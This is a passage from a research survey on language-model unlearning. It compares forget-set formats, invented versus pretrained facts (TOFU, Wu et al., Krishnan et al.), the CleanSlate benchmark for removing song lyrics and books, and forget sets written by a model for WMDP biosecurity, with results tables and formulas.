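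*DUET* comes closer, because it ran the same methods on both formats. The forget data was either the Harry Potter books, about 1.44 million tokens, or 100 question-answer pairs drawn from them. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the test had 500 questions about the books and 100 on other subjects. Both methods below penalized changed predictions on the retain set.

| Forget data | Answers about the books | Answers on other subjects |
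|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 84.3 |
| Gradient ascent, books | 38.3 | 78.7 |
| Gradient ascent, question-answer pairs | 36.9 | 85.0 |
| NPO, books | 33.6 | 80.3 |
| NPO, question-answer pairs | 25.6 | 26.4 |

Training on questions gave only a small gain for gradient ascent, even though the test also used questions. With NPO, the model forgot more about the books, but its answers on other subjects collapsed. The paper's own method uses the original model as a teacher, told to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and trains the model to match the teacher's most likely next tokens. With only the 100 questions as forget data, the score on the books fell to 6.0 and the score on other subjects stayed at 78.3.

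The most direct evidence on format comes from a test in which models continued passages about Harry Potter, where a lower score means less recall. The original model scored 26.5. Refusal training on questions alone didn't reduce recall, scoring 35.7, while the paper's method scored 7.1 after training on questions. When the researchers rewrote the same training material as statements, the method's score fell to 1.6, and its performance on general passages improved from 55.3 to 67.2. They also changed the teacher's instruction to fit the new task, so some of the gain may come from that.

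Even rewording a question can undo much of the effect of unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer when differently phrased questions covered the same claims. Forgetting also looked stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions.

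### Choosing a format for a target

Documents are the obvious choice for unlearning a work's exact wording, because a hundred questions about a novel contain very little of its text. In MUSE, several methods can reduce copying to about the level of the retrained reference, though often with heavy damage elsewhere. Real documents are also necessary when a person objects to the use of her record, because questions and stand-in texts don't identify the record's influence on the weights, and nobody can build the retrained reference without the record.

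Questions and answers suit a single fact, such as an address, because they concentrate training on the words that reveal it. The transfer results are a good reason to add plain statements and several differently worded questions. Refusal training on questions alone is a poor choice if anyone might ask for the fact in another form.

Plain text is attractive when the target is a person or a whole domain, because there is no complete list of facts to turn into questions. Stand-in text can be used where the originals are missing. But questions can work for these targets too. *DUET* reports results on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test, for Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Refusal training left the model's accuracy at about 64%, while RMU with a retain set cut it to 32% and the paper's own method cut it to 29% using 200 questions. The unlearning method seems to matter at least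 as much as the data format.

None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of format. The comparison on the Harry Potter books changes the amount of forget data about a thousandfold as well as its format. A fair test would put the same facts into documents, questions and stand-in texts of equal length, apply the same unlearning method to each, and test every resulting model in every format. *DUET*, for instance, doesn't report how its model trained on statements scores on questions. All these results also come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may connect different phrasings of a fact more closely.

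The least explored comparison is between stand-in texts and the documents they replace. MUSE would allow it, since it includes the original articles and a retrained reference model. Researchers could write substitutes for the BBC articles, unlearn with only those, and measure how far the result falls short of unlearning with the real articles.

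## Is forgetting invented facts the same as forgetting facts learned in pretraining?

If a chatbot can give Ines Varga's address, it probably learned it in pretraining, the long first round of training on web text. Many unlearning experiments instead remove facts that researchers invented and taught to a finished model shortly beforehand. The best-known source of such facts is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for language models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the two kinds of fact respond differently to unlearning.

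### How TOFU works

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 200 author profiles. Their first prompt was loose and produced authors who were too similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, many in August, and their book titles often used words such as "echoes" and "whispers". A model with the same tendencies as GPT-4 might guess such answers without having learned them. The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

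They then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on this small dataset. Training made five passes over the 4,000 question-answer pairs, and the loss was computed only on the answers. The overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the true answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98. It didn't start at zero, probably because the true answers repeat words from the questions.

The forget set is everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The retrained reference is the pretrained model fine-tuned on only the other authors. No text outside the dataset mentions these people, so the forget set includes every text about the authors to be forgotten, and the reference model has seen none of them.

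### Forget quality and model utility

Forget quality starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$ in the forget set, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

$$R=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{s(a)}{s(\tilde a)},\qquad s(a)=P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $P(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ after the question, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length of $|a|$ tokens. A model that knows the fact usually has a low ratio, because it finds the right answer more probable than the wrong ones. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it used.

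The evaluation computes $R$ for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the two sets of ratios,

$$D=\sup_r\,\lvert F_U(r)-F_R(r)\rvert,$$

where $F_U(r)$ and $F_R(r)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the reference have a ratio of at most $r$. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored about $2\times10^{-19}$ on the 20-author forget set, so the test could easily tell it from the reference. With two authors the test has 40 questions to go on, and with twenty authors it has 400, so the same gap between models gives a much higher score on the small set.

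Model utility measures how well a model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It combines three metrics (the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better) on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one low result pulls it down sharply. If eight results are 0.9 and the last is 0.01, the harmonic mean is about 0.08, while the ordinary average is 0.80.

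In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B got a forget quality above 0.01 on the two-author set. Some scored well on larger sets, but the resulting models were unusable. The damage was worst for knowledge similar to what was being forgotten. When gradient ascent with a retain loss removed ten authors, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated quickly, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly changed. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set, out of a maximum of 1.

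### What fine-tuning teaches

In TOFU, a model learns each fact from one question and answer, repeated five times. A model may have learned a pretraining fact from news stories, lists, jokes and passing mentions, along with other facts that depend on it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on sentences about invented people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." When the model trained on one wording of each fact, it gave the key word a probability of 0.95 in the training sentences but only 0.47 in new wordings. When it trained on three wordings of each fact, the probability in new wordings was 0.68.

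Injected facts may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, since little else in the model depends on them and a method only has to undo some recent training. Testing on injected facts may also favor the wrong kind of method. TOFU uses a question-and-answer format for the fine-tuning data, the forget set and the test. A method that only disrupts question answering can therefore score well, because TOFU never tests whether the model can still state the facts in ordinary prose.

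### Wording and paragraphs

Wu and colleagues varied how a model learned facts and then made it unlearn some of them, using extended versions of two existing datasets. Eval-DU+ builds on a benchmark that tests whether forgetting extends to implied facts. It has 862 facts, written as statements, about the families and lives of 100 invented people. TOFU+ rewrites TOFU's question-answer pairs in several wordings and also merges each invented author's 20 pairs into one long answer.

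Besides gradient ascent, they used a method called task vectors. It trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget texts, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. Wu and colleagues ran each method at many strengths and plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be retained survived against how much of the target knowledge survived, both relative to the starting point. The area under that curve is 0.5 if the two disappear at the same rate, and higher if the facts meant to be retained last longer. The table gives this area for Llama2-7B, with three new wordings of each fact as forget data.

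| How the model learned the facts | Eval-DU+, gradient ascent | Eval-DU+, task vectors | TOFU+, gradient ascent | TOFU+, task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording each | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings for forget facts only | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for retain facts only | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
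| Paragraphs, removing scattered facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Paragraphs, removing whole people | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, removing scattered facts | 0.60 | 0.69 | Not run | Not run |

Teaching the model a person's facts together in one paragraph made the biggest difference. Removing one or two of those facts then removed the rest at nearly the same rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model ties all the facts to the person's name. Giving each fact its own sentence solved most of the problem for Llama2-7B but did little for the newer Qwen3-4B, where the area rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 with gradient ascent and from 0.58 to 0.59 with task vectors.

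The effects of rewording are smaller, and on TOFU+ the penalty for rewording the forget facts is just 0.01. A fact in three wordings also appears three times as often, so the experiment can't separate variety from repetition. A method can also have a good area and still cause large losses on the retained facts. With one wording per fact on Eval-DU+, the probability of the retained facts had fallen from about 0.47 to 0.17 by the time gradient ascent had lowered that of the forget facts to 0.1.

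Biographical facts on the web usually appear together in paragraphs, and many removal requests cover only some of them. Ines Varga wants her address and illness removed but not her job, which is the hard case in this experiment. TOFU's standard task removes every fact about an author. On TOFU+, adding a retain loss widened the gap between removing whole authors (0.73) and removing scattered facts (0.48).

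Pretraining also gives most facts many wordings, which helped a little in these results when every fact had them. It isn't clear how the two effects combine at that scale. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, since outsiders rarely know what a public model was trained on, though on Eval-DU+ they used the same loss as pretraining.

### Facts the model has met many times

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models (20 to 210 million weights) from scratch so that invented facts were part of pretraining. The corpus had 10,000 fake biographies and questions about half of the people, and one group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers as forget data.

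In the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the target questions below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. When the model had to complete a biography instead, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people. Refusal training left accuracy on biography completion at 98% or above in both groups. The model had stopped answering the questions but could still complete the biographies, which a question-only test like TOFU's would not detect. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, the gap between the two tests widened as the models grew.

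Krishnan and colleagues tested whether this holds for real facts using OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They collected questions about capitals, authors of books and assorted Wikipedia facts, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. Typical counts in the frequent group were at least 100 times those in the infrequent group. For the same loss of general ability, the methods removed infrequent facts more thoroughly. The model sometimes stopped answering reworded questions about frequent facts, but it still scored at least 99% on true-or-false questions about them.

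The OLMo result is the more realistic of the two but harder to interpret. A country's capital appears often in the corpus and is tied to thousands of other facts, and either could make it hard to remove. The small models don't have that problem, because the researchers assigned every attribute at random. However, repetition is still confounded with variety of wording, because the extra copies of a biography used freshly drawn templates.

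### The same method on both kinds of fact

The most direct comparison uses models that handle images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, fine-tuned two models on the invented ones, and used NPO with identical settings to unlearn both the real and the invented sets. Performance on the injected knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while performance on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

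The same paper offers a theoretical reason. Undoing fine-tuning need not cost anything, because the earlier weights still exist and anyone can go back to them. For pretrained knowledge, the paper proves under certain assumptions that

$$s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0)-s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)\;\geq\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\;>\;0.$$

The left side is the increase in loss on knowledge that the model should keep, as its weights go from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_u$. The required drop in the target score is $\gamma$, and $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The bound seems to follow from two steps. Lowering the target score by $\gamma$ means moving the weights at least a distance $\gamma/K$, and moving them a distance $d$ raises the loss by at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$. The bound is positive only when $\gamma>2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so it applies only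 to substantial forgetting. If so, the assumptions already rule out moving the weights far without harming something else, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

Restoring the pretrained weights doesn't quite work for TOFU, because it would remove the 180 authors the model is supposed to keep along with the 20 it is supposed to forget.

The paper also finds that unlearning can affect pretrained knowledge. The SCRUB method cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on image-based classification questions about real targets from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the retained concepts fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. But when the same kind of question was asked in text alone, the model still answered 41.2% of the questions about the targets correctly. The comparison with invented faces also uses one shared group of settings, although the paper shows that changing the learning rate can reverse which of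 two methods performs better. NPO might need a higher rate for pretrained facts.

Text-only evidence is more mixed. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared unlearning methods with knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model, on real facts known from pretraining and on PISTOL, a dataset that models learn through fine-tuning. Editing methods were two of the four methods that ranked in the top two on both forgetting and retaining for the real facts, but only one of five for PISTOL. The counts are small and the datasets differ in more than their origin, but the results suggest that a ranking from injected facts may not hold for pretrained ones. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), however, reports that its method worked on both pretrained knowledge and 20 entities from TOFU, using Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

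In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this comparison from 28,600 Wikidata facts, each with a popularity label. The benchmark is called DUET but is unrelated to the question-only method of the same name.

### Is invented data good enough?

Maini and colleagues make a strong case for testing unlearning on invented facts. The researcher knows the only source of every fact, can train a reference model without the facts to be forgotten, and exposes no one's private life. They also argue that their TOFU benchmark resembles the requests that matter most. They expect people to use the right to be forgotten on documents that are rare in the training data, rather than on presidents or pop stars, whose details are public and widespread. Their model case is a private individual with a single Wikipedia article.

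The arguments about control and harm are sound. Even the evidence against TOFU depends on invented facts, because nobody could have varied the wording or frequency of real facts so precisely. The frequency results also partly support the argument about rare people, since rare facts were easier to remove.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, though. An article about a private person mixes sensitive facts with harmless ones in the same paragraph, and Wu and colleagues found unlearning nearly useless in that setting. Fine-tuning also raises recall of facts about TOFU's fictional authors to 0.98, far above what a model would probably remember from one article among billions. So TOFU's facts are rare, but the model knows them unusually well and in an unusually narrow form.

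Training small models from scratch, as Krishnan and colleagues did, keeps control over what the model learns and comes closer to pretraining. But a model with 210 million weights is far smaller than the chatbots in use.

### What a TOFU score can support

A good TOFU score is fairly direct evidence that an unlearning method will work for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records and later has to delete some of them. As in TOFU, the model learns the facts after pretraining, the company has the texts, and it can afford to train a reference model. Still, the score applies most clearly to records that are learned one fact at a time and deleted in full.

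For facts learned in pretraining, a good TOFU score shows that a method can work when the forget set is complete and the retain set is exact. Maini and colleagues say that TOFU supplies both sets and that finding them is a separate challenge. The score gives no reason to think that Ines Varga's address is gone from a model pretrained on a newspaper article about her. It is also weak evidence for choosing between methods, given the results on editing. Failure on TOFU is stronger evidence against a method than success is for it, but failure isn't conclusive, because some techniques seem better suited to pretrained facts.

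Researchers can test unlearning on both invented facts and facts learned in pretraining. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) does both, evaluating its method on 40 TOFU questions about invented people and on FaithUn, which covers real people. Researchers can also use RWKU, which covers famous people, for the second kind of test. Neither FaithUn nor RWKU comes with a retrained reference model.

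## Which texts should be forgotten when the request names only a song or a book?

TOFU supplies a ready-made forget set, but someone who wants a song removed usually has only the song. Suppose a music publisher asks a company to stop its chatbot from reciting "Never Gonna Give You Up". The publisher can send the lyrics, but nobody knows which documents, in a corpus of perhaps trillions of tokens, led the model to recite them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of choosing those texts forget set curation and introduces a benchmark, CleanSlate, to study it.

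In CleanSlate, a request names some works, a curator (a procedure for choosing data) produces a forget set, an unlearning method updates the model, and tests compare the model before and after. The goal is for the model to stop reproducing a work's exact wording but still know its author, its plot and the facts in it.

### The corpus footprint

Jha and colleagues use the term "corpus footprint" for all the passages in a corpus that could help a model continue a work. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a sandwich review.

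They measured the literal part of the footprint with n-grams, which here are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For a work $w$ of $m$ words and a corpus $\mathcal{C}$, coverage is

$$\mathrm{cov}_{\geq N}(w;\mathcal{C})=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j:\text{word } j \text{ lies in a run of at least } N \text{ words of } w \text{ that occurs in } \mathcal{C}\,\}.$$

If a corpus contains the first six words of a ten-word line and no other five-word run from it, the line's coverage at $N=5$ is 60%. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" have 94.2% coverage at $N=5$ and 56.4% at $N=25$ in the Dolmino mix, a corpus used late in training the open Olmo 3 models. The matches come from at least 147 documents.

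The five-word figure overstates copying, because a huge corpus contains many five-word runs from almost any English text. Of the benchmark's works, 98.6% had at least one such match in the Dolmino mix. The 25-word figure is better evidence of copying. Both figures miss copies with small changes, because a different capital letter or line break prevents a match, just as a misspelled surname hid the forum thread about Ines Varga.

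A work's footprint grows in two ways. In outward diffusion, people copy and quote the work after its release. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a snapshot of the web from January 2025 had 100% coverage of it at 50 words. In inward diffusion, a new work contains language that was already in the corpus. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd has about 20% coverage at seven words in a corpus that predates the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910. A curator that treated every match as a copy of the song would put the poem in the forget set too.

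### Why shared wording is a weak guide to cause

Curators searching for matching text assume that the model learned to recite the work from that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. For 151,598 documents, it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

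When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word. They then deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. This removed nearly a third of the corpus, and the new model still completed about 1%. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy deletion with a model of similar size and a larger corpus, and their model completed 74.4%.

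Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found a near-copy of every one, so the result doesn't mean that models can invent long passages that happen to match a deleted text. Many of the sequences came from templates, such as a genealogy site that prints the same sentences about each surname. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The result still matters for famous songs, which have many near-copies. The second model is a retrained reference, so exact wording can survive retraining.

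A model can also learn a text from near-copies that share no long run of words with it. Liu and colleagues took texts that their models had not seen, made many versions with about half the tokens replaced at random, and trained the models on those versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could then complete the original texts. Web pages don't normally contain this many errors, but a careless transcription of a song has a milder form of the same damage.

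Search can also find matching texts that had little effect on the model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to trace a model's factual answers to its training data. One is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The other is a gradient method, which compares the changes to the weights that each text would cause. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The gradient method was better at finding passages that made the answer more probable when the model trained on them once more, though some of those passages only reinforced general patterns, such as common names.

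These results are about facts, and search should do better with lyrics. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. BM25, a keyword search method, did well because the invented names were distinctive. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK, a gradient method, found fell from about 90% to under 10%. Gradient methods beat BM25 in *DATE-LM* (2025), but only after the researchers broke the overlap in wording between questions and sources. A song has distinctive wording and many copies, both of which favour BM25.

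### When a model counts as able to recite a passage

CleanSlate measures recitation by extractability. It divides a work into windows, each with a prefix $x$ of 100 characters and a suffix $z$ of the next 100, and starts a new window every ten characters. The probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact suffix is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}),$$

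and the window is extractable if $p_z\geq 0.001$. A suffix of 100 characters is roughly 25 tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.76, then $p_z=0.76^{25}\approx 0.00105$, so the window just qualifies, and a user would get the exact passage about once in 950 attempts. At 0.75 per token the product is about 0.00075 and the window doesn't qualify.

The threshold comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. For the 50-token suffixes they used, it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. To check for false positives, they also tested books published after the models' training, and no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

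Jha and colleagues kept the threshold but roughly halved the length, which makes the threshold much easier to reach. At 0.76 per token, a 50-token suffix has a probability of about one in a million. But text can be extractable without having been memorised. In their data, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B both assigned high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after they were trained, because the chorus repeats and the prefix makes the suffix predictable.

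Models also differ in which texts they can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, although most of the models they tested hadn't memorised most books. CleanSlate therefore profiles each model separately and counts a work as extractable for that model if at least 5% of the work's windows are extractable.

### The benchmark and its curators

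The benchmark contains 50 books, most of them from the free library Project Gutenberg, and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 between 1970 and 2025. It also has 12,088 question-answer pairs about details in the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep. Six further tests measure general abilities, including maths, reasoning, reading and coding.

Jha and colleagues ran the benchmark on six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each request named 50 works that the model could partly recite, or 38 for Olmo-3-7B, because only 38 qualified. The other works in the benchmark tested for damage, since the model was supposed to go on reciting them as before. The researchers compared four curators:

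- Two used BM25 to search for the 100 text segments most similar to each work, one in a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and one in the Dolmino mix. They cut the segments into windows and kept at most 128 per work.
- One searched the Dolmino mix for exact matches of at least 20 characters and took windows around the longest matches.
- The "evaluation-aware" curator skipped the search and cut the requested work itself into windows, the same ones that the test uses.

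The BM25 curators take windows from anywhere in a segment of up to 2,000 characters. If the segment is the food review, many windows contain only prose about a sandwich, and the unlearning method trains against them. A company could have a language model discard such windows before unlearning.

### Search against the work's own text

The table gives averages over the six models, with SimNPO as the unlearning method. The first two columns show how far the number of extractable windows fell, and the last two show changes in accuracy in percentage points.

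| Curator | Requested works | Other works | Questions about the works | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, Dolmino mix | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, Dolmino mix | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, the three search curators removed little and damaged the other works at least as much as the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. With the first curator, extraction of the requested works fell by 43.1% for Olmo-3-32B and by 1.0% for Olmo-3-7B. Unlearning was least selective for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 28.9% of its 599 extractable windows from the requested works (about 170) and 51.2% of the 11,130 from other works (about 5,700).

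Results with the evaluation-aware curator show that SimNPO can suppress these works in every model when it trains on the right windows, but some models suffered severe general damage. Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about the works fell from 34.7% to about 13%, so it lost facts that the request did not cover.

The damage to the other works is harder to judge. A company that worries about copyright may be glad if its model recites fewer pop songs in general. But someone who wants a poem by Edgar Allan Poe, which is long out of copyright, would notice the loss.

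### One forget set, three unlearning methods

Jha and colleagues then ran SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU on identical forget sets. The results are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, so the SimNPO figures differ from those above.

| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining sample | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
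| BM25, pretraining sample | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL suppressed the works almost completely using the texts found by search, so SimNPO's weak results with the same texts don't show that search found the wrong ones. On the BM25 set, RMU cut extraction by 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, where it also lowered general ability by 38.5 points, but it had almost no effect on the other two models. Its average on that set therefore doesn't describe any of the three.

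UNDIAL's 98.2% does not show that search succeeded, because the other works, which nobody had searched for, lost 83.5% of their extractable windows. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a general loss of the ability to recite, and the choice of texts may have had little influence on it. The comparison is imperfect because the requested works were chosen for being easy to extract. A control run on the lyrics of unrelated songs would show how much the right texts add.

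The gap between the methods may also be partly due to their settings. SimNPO made one pass over the forget set with a weight of 0.125 on the forget loss, while UNDIAL made two passes with a weight of 1. Jha and colleagues report a single configuration for each method, so SimNPO might have done better with the BM25 sets if tuned.

### How far the results reach

The forget sets also differed in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evaluation-aware set had 8,513 windows and the BM25 set from the pretraining sample had 2,901, so the first gave the model about three times as many training steps. For Olmo-3-32B, the ratio was about 25. Size alone can't explain the differences in forgetting, because the BM25 set from the Dolmino mix gave Llama-3.1-8B more than twice as many windows as the pretraining-sample set and produced less forgetting. With Qwen3-8B, the evaluation-aware set was only 1.6 times as large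 as the Dolmino set, yet SimNPO's forgetting rose from 2.3% to 100%.

A bigger set isn't necessarily better either. Only 7% of the windows in Llama-3.1-8B's evaluation-aware set were extractable before unlearning, so most of the training targeted text the model couldn't recite. Jha and colleagues cite findings that small subsets of a forget set can work as well as the whole. A curator that kept only the extractable windows might do less damage.

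CleanSlate presents the evaluation-aware curator as a check on the test, because in practice a curator wouldn't know the test windows. This objection is weaker for exact wording, since the publisher has the lyrics and the company can cut them into windows without searching any corpus. With UNDIAL, the evaluation-aware curator's forget set removed every extractable window in three models without lowering general abilities on average, so cutting up the lyrics is a better starting point than search for this kind of request. The result still looks better than it should because the training and test windows match exactly. CleanSlate prompts with about 25 tokens, but Cooper and colleagues found that prefixes of up to 800 tokens drew out passages that shorter ones didn't, so a user who pastes in a whole verse might still get the next one.

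The retain set may have caused some of the damage to other works. In every run it consisted of 1,646 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the retain loss never trained the model to keep any song lyrics. Adding lyrics from songs outside the request to the retain set would test whether the damage comes from the overlap between footprints, as Jha and colleagues suggest, or from the lack of lyrics in the retain set.

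CleanSlate also tests only for verbatim wording, so a model that passes could still translate the song or paraphrase it line by line. When a request names a person or a field of knowledge, the company has no lyrics to split into pieces and would have to rely on search or on texts written for the purpose. The evidence that matching texts by shared words misses part of the cause matters more in these cases.

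## Can a language model write the forget set?

A publisher that wants song lyrics removed can send the lyrics, but a request to remove biosecurity knowledge comes with no text. Experts can collect some, as they did for WMDP, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* that this may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They tried having a language model write the text instead, given only the name of the domain.

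### A textbook from a domain name

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write textbook chapters on the domain in four steps:

1. They asked it for the names of ten subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, they asked for 20 points that a textbook should cover, once for each of four levels of reader. That makes 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 points.
3. They asked for five chapters on each point, or 4,000 chapters in all.
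4. They divided the chapters into short passages and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

The prompts tell the model to write as a scholar with more than 20 years in the field and ask for engaging, age-appropriate writing, and the output reads that way. One passage in the biosecurity set explains that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures, and another recommends involving indigenous peoples in biosecurity policy. Neither passage would help anyone build a weapon. If unlearning on such text removes hazardous knowledge, it probably does so by weakening the model across the whole subject.

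### One score for forgetting and damage

Zhu and colleagues measured forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. For general ability they used school maths problems (GSM8K), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Their utility score combines the two:

$$U=\frac{1}{2}\left(100\cdot\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}+S_r\right).$$

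$A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies on the target domain before and after unlearning. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on the general tests, which is negative when the model gets worse on them. A model that doesn't change scores zero.

When Mistral-7B was unlearned with RMU on the biosecurity textbooks, its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54.2%, and its general ability fell by 5.2%. The score is half the difference between these two drops, (54.2 − 5.2)/2 = 24.5. A model that dropped to pure guessing with no loss of general ability would score about 31.5. The same paper lists this run again in an ablation with the same biology accuracy but a 9.4% loss of general ability and a score of 22.4, so a two-point gap between forget sets is weak evidence that one is better.

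The score also doesn't reflect damage to knowledge close to the target. Zhu and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity from Llama 3 with representation rerouting, which turns the model's activations on forget texts away from their original direction. General ability didn't fall, and the score was good, at 22.6. But accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions, some of which surely test harmless knowledge, fell from 77% to 35%.

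The scores may also be optimistic for a more ordinary reason. Zhu and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each combination of model, method and forget set, and selected the three with the highest utility. They therefore used the WMDP questions both to help choose the settings and to evaluate them.

### Textbooks against the alternatives

They compared the textbooks with four kinds of forget set:

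- The expert sets from WMDP contain research papers on biological threats and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, that a keyword search found.
- The keyword sets contain 20,000 short facts each, which GPT-4o-mini wrote when asked for key facts about biosecurity or cybersecurity.
- The filtered sets come from existing collections, with the filter set to "Biology" or "Computer Science".
- CTFTime contains write-ups from hacking contests, scraped from the website of that name.

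The textbooks consistently beat the keyword and filtered sets. Against the expert sets, the result depends on the model and the method. After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3 still answered 49.2% of the biology questions correctly when trained on the textbooks, but only 27.8% when trained on the expert papers. With a method that pushes the model's predictions on forget texts towards chance, Mistral's biology accuracy was lower after training on the expert papers (38.8% against 48.8%), but its cybersecurity accuracy was lower after training on the textbooks (27.6% against 33.8%). On Llama 3.1, the same method hardly changed cybersecurity accuracy, whichever set it used.

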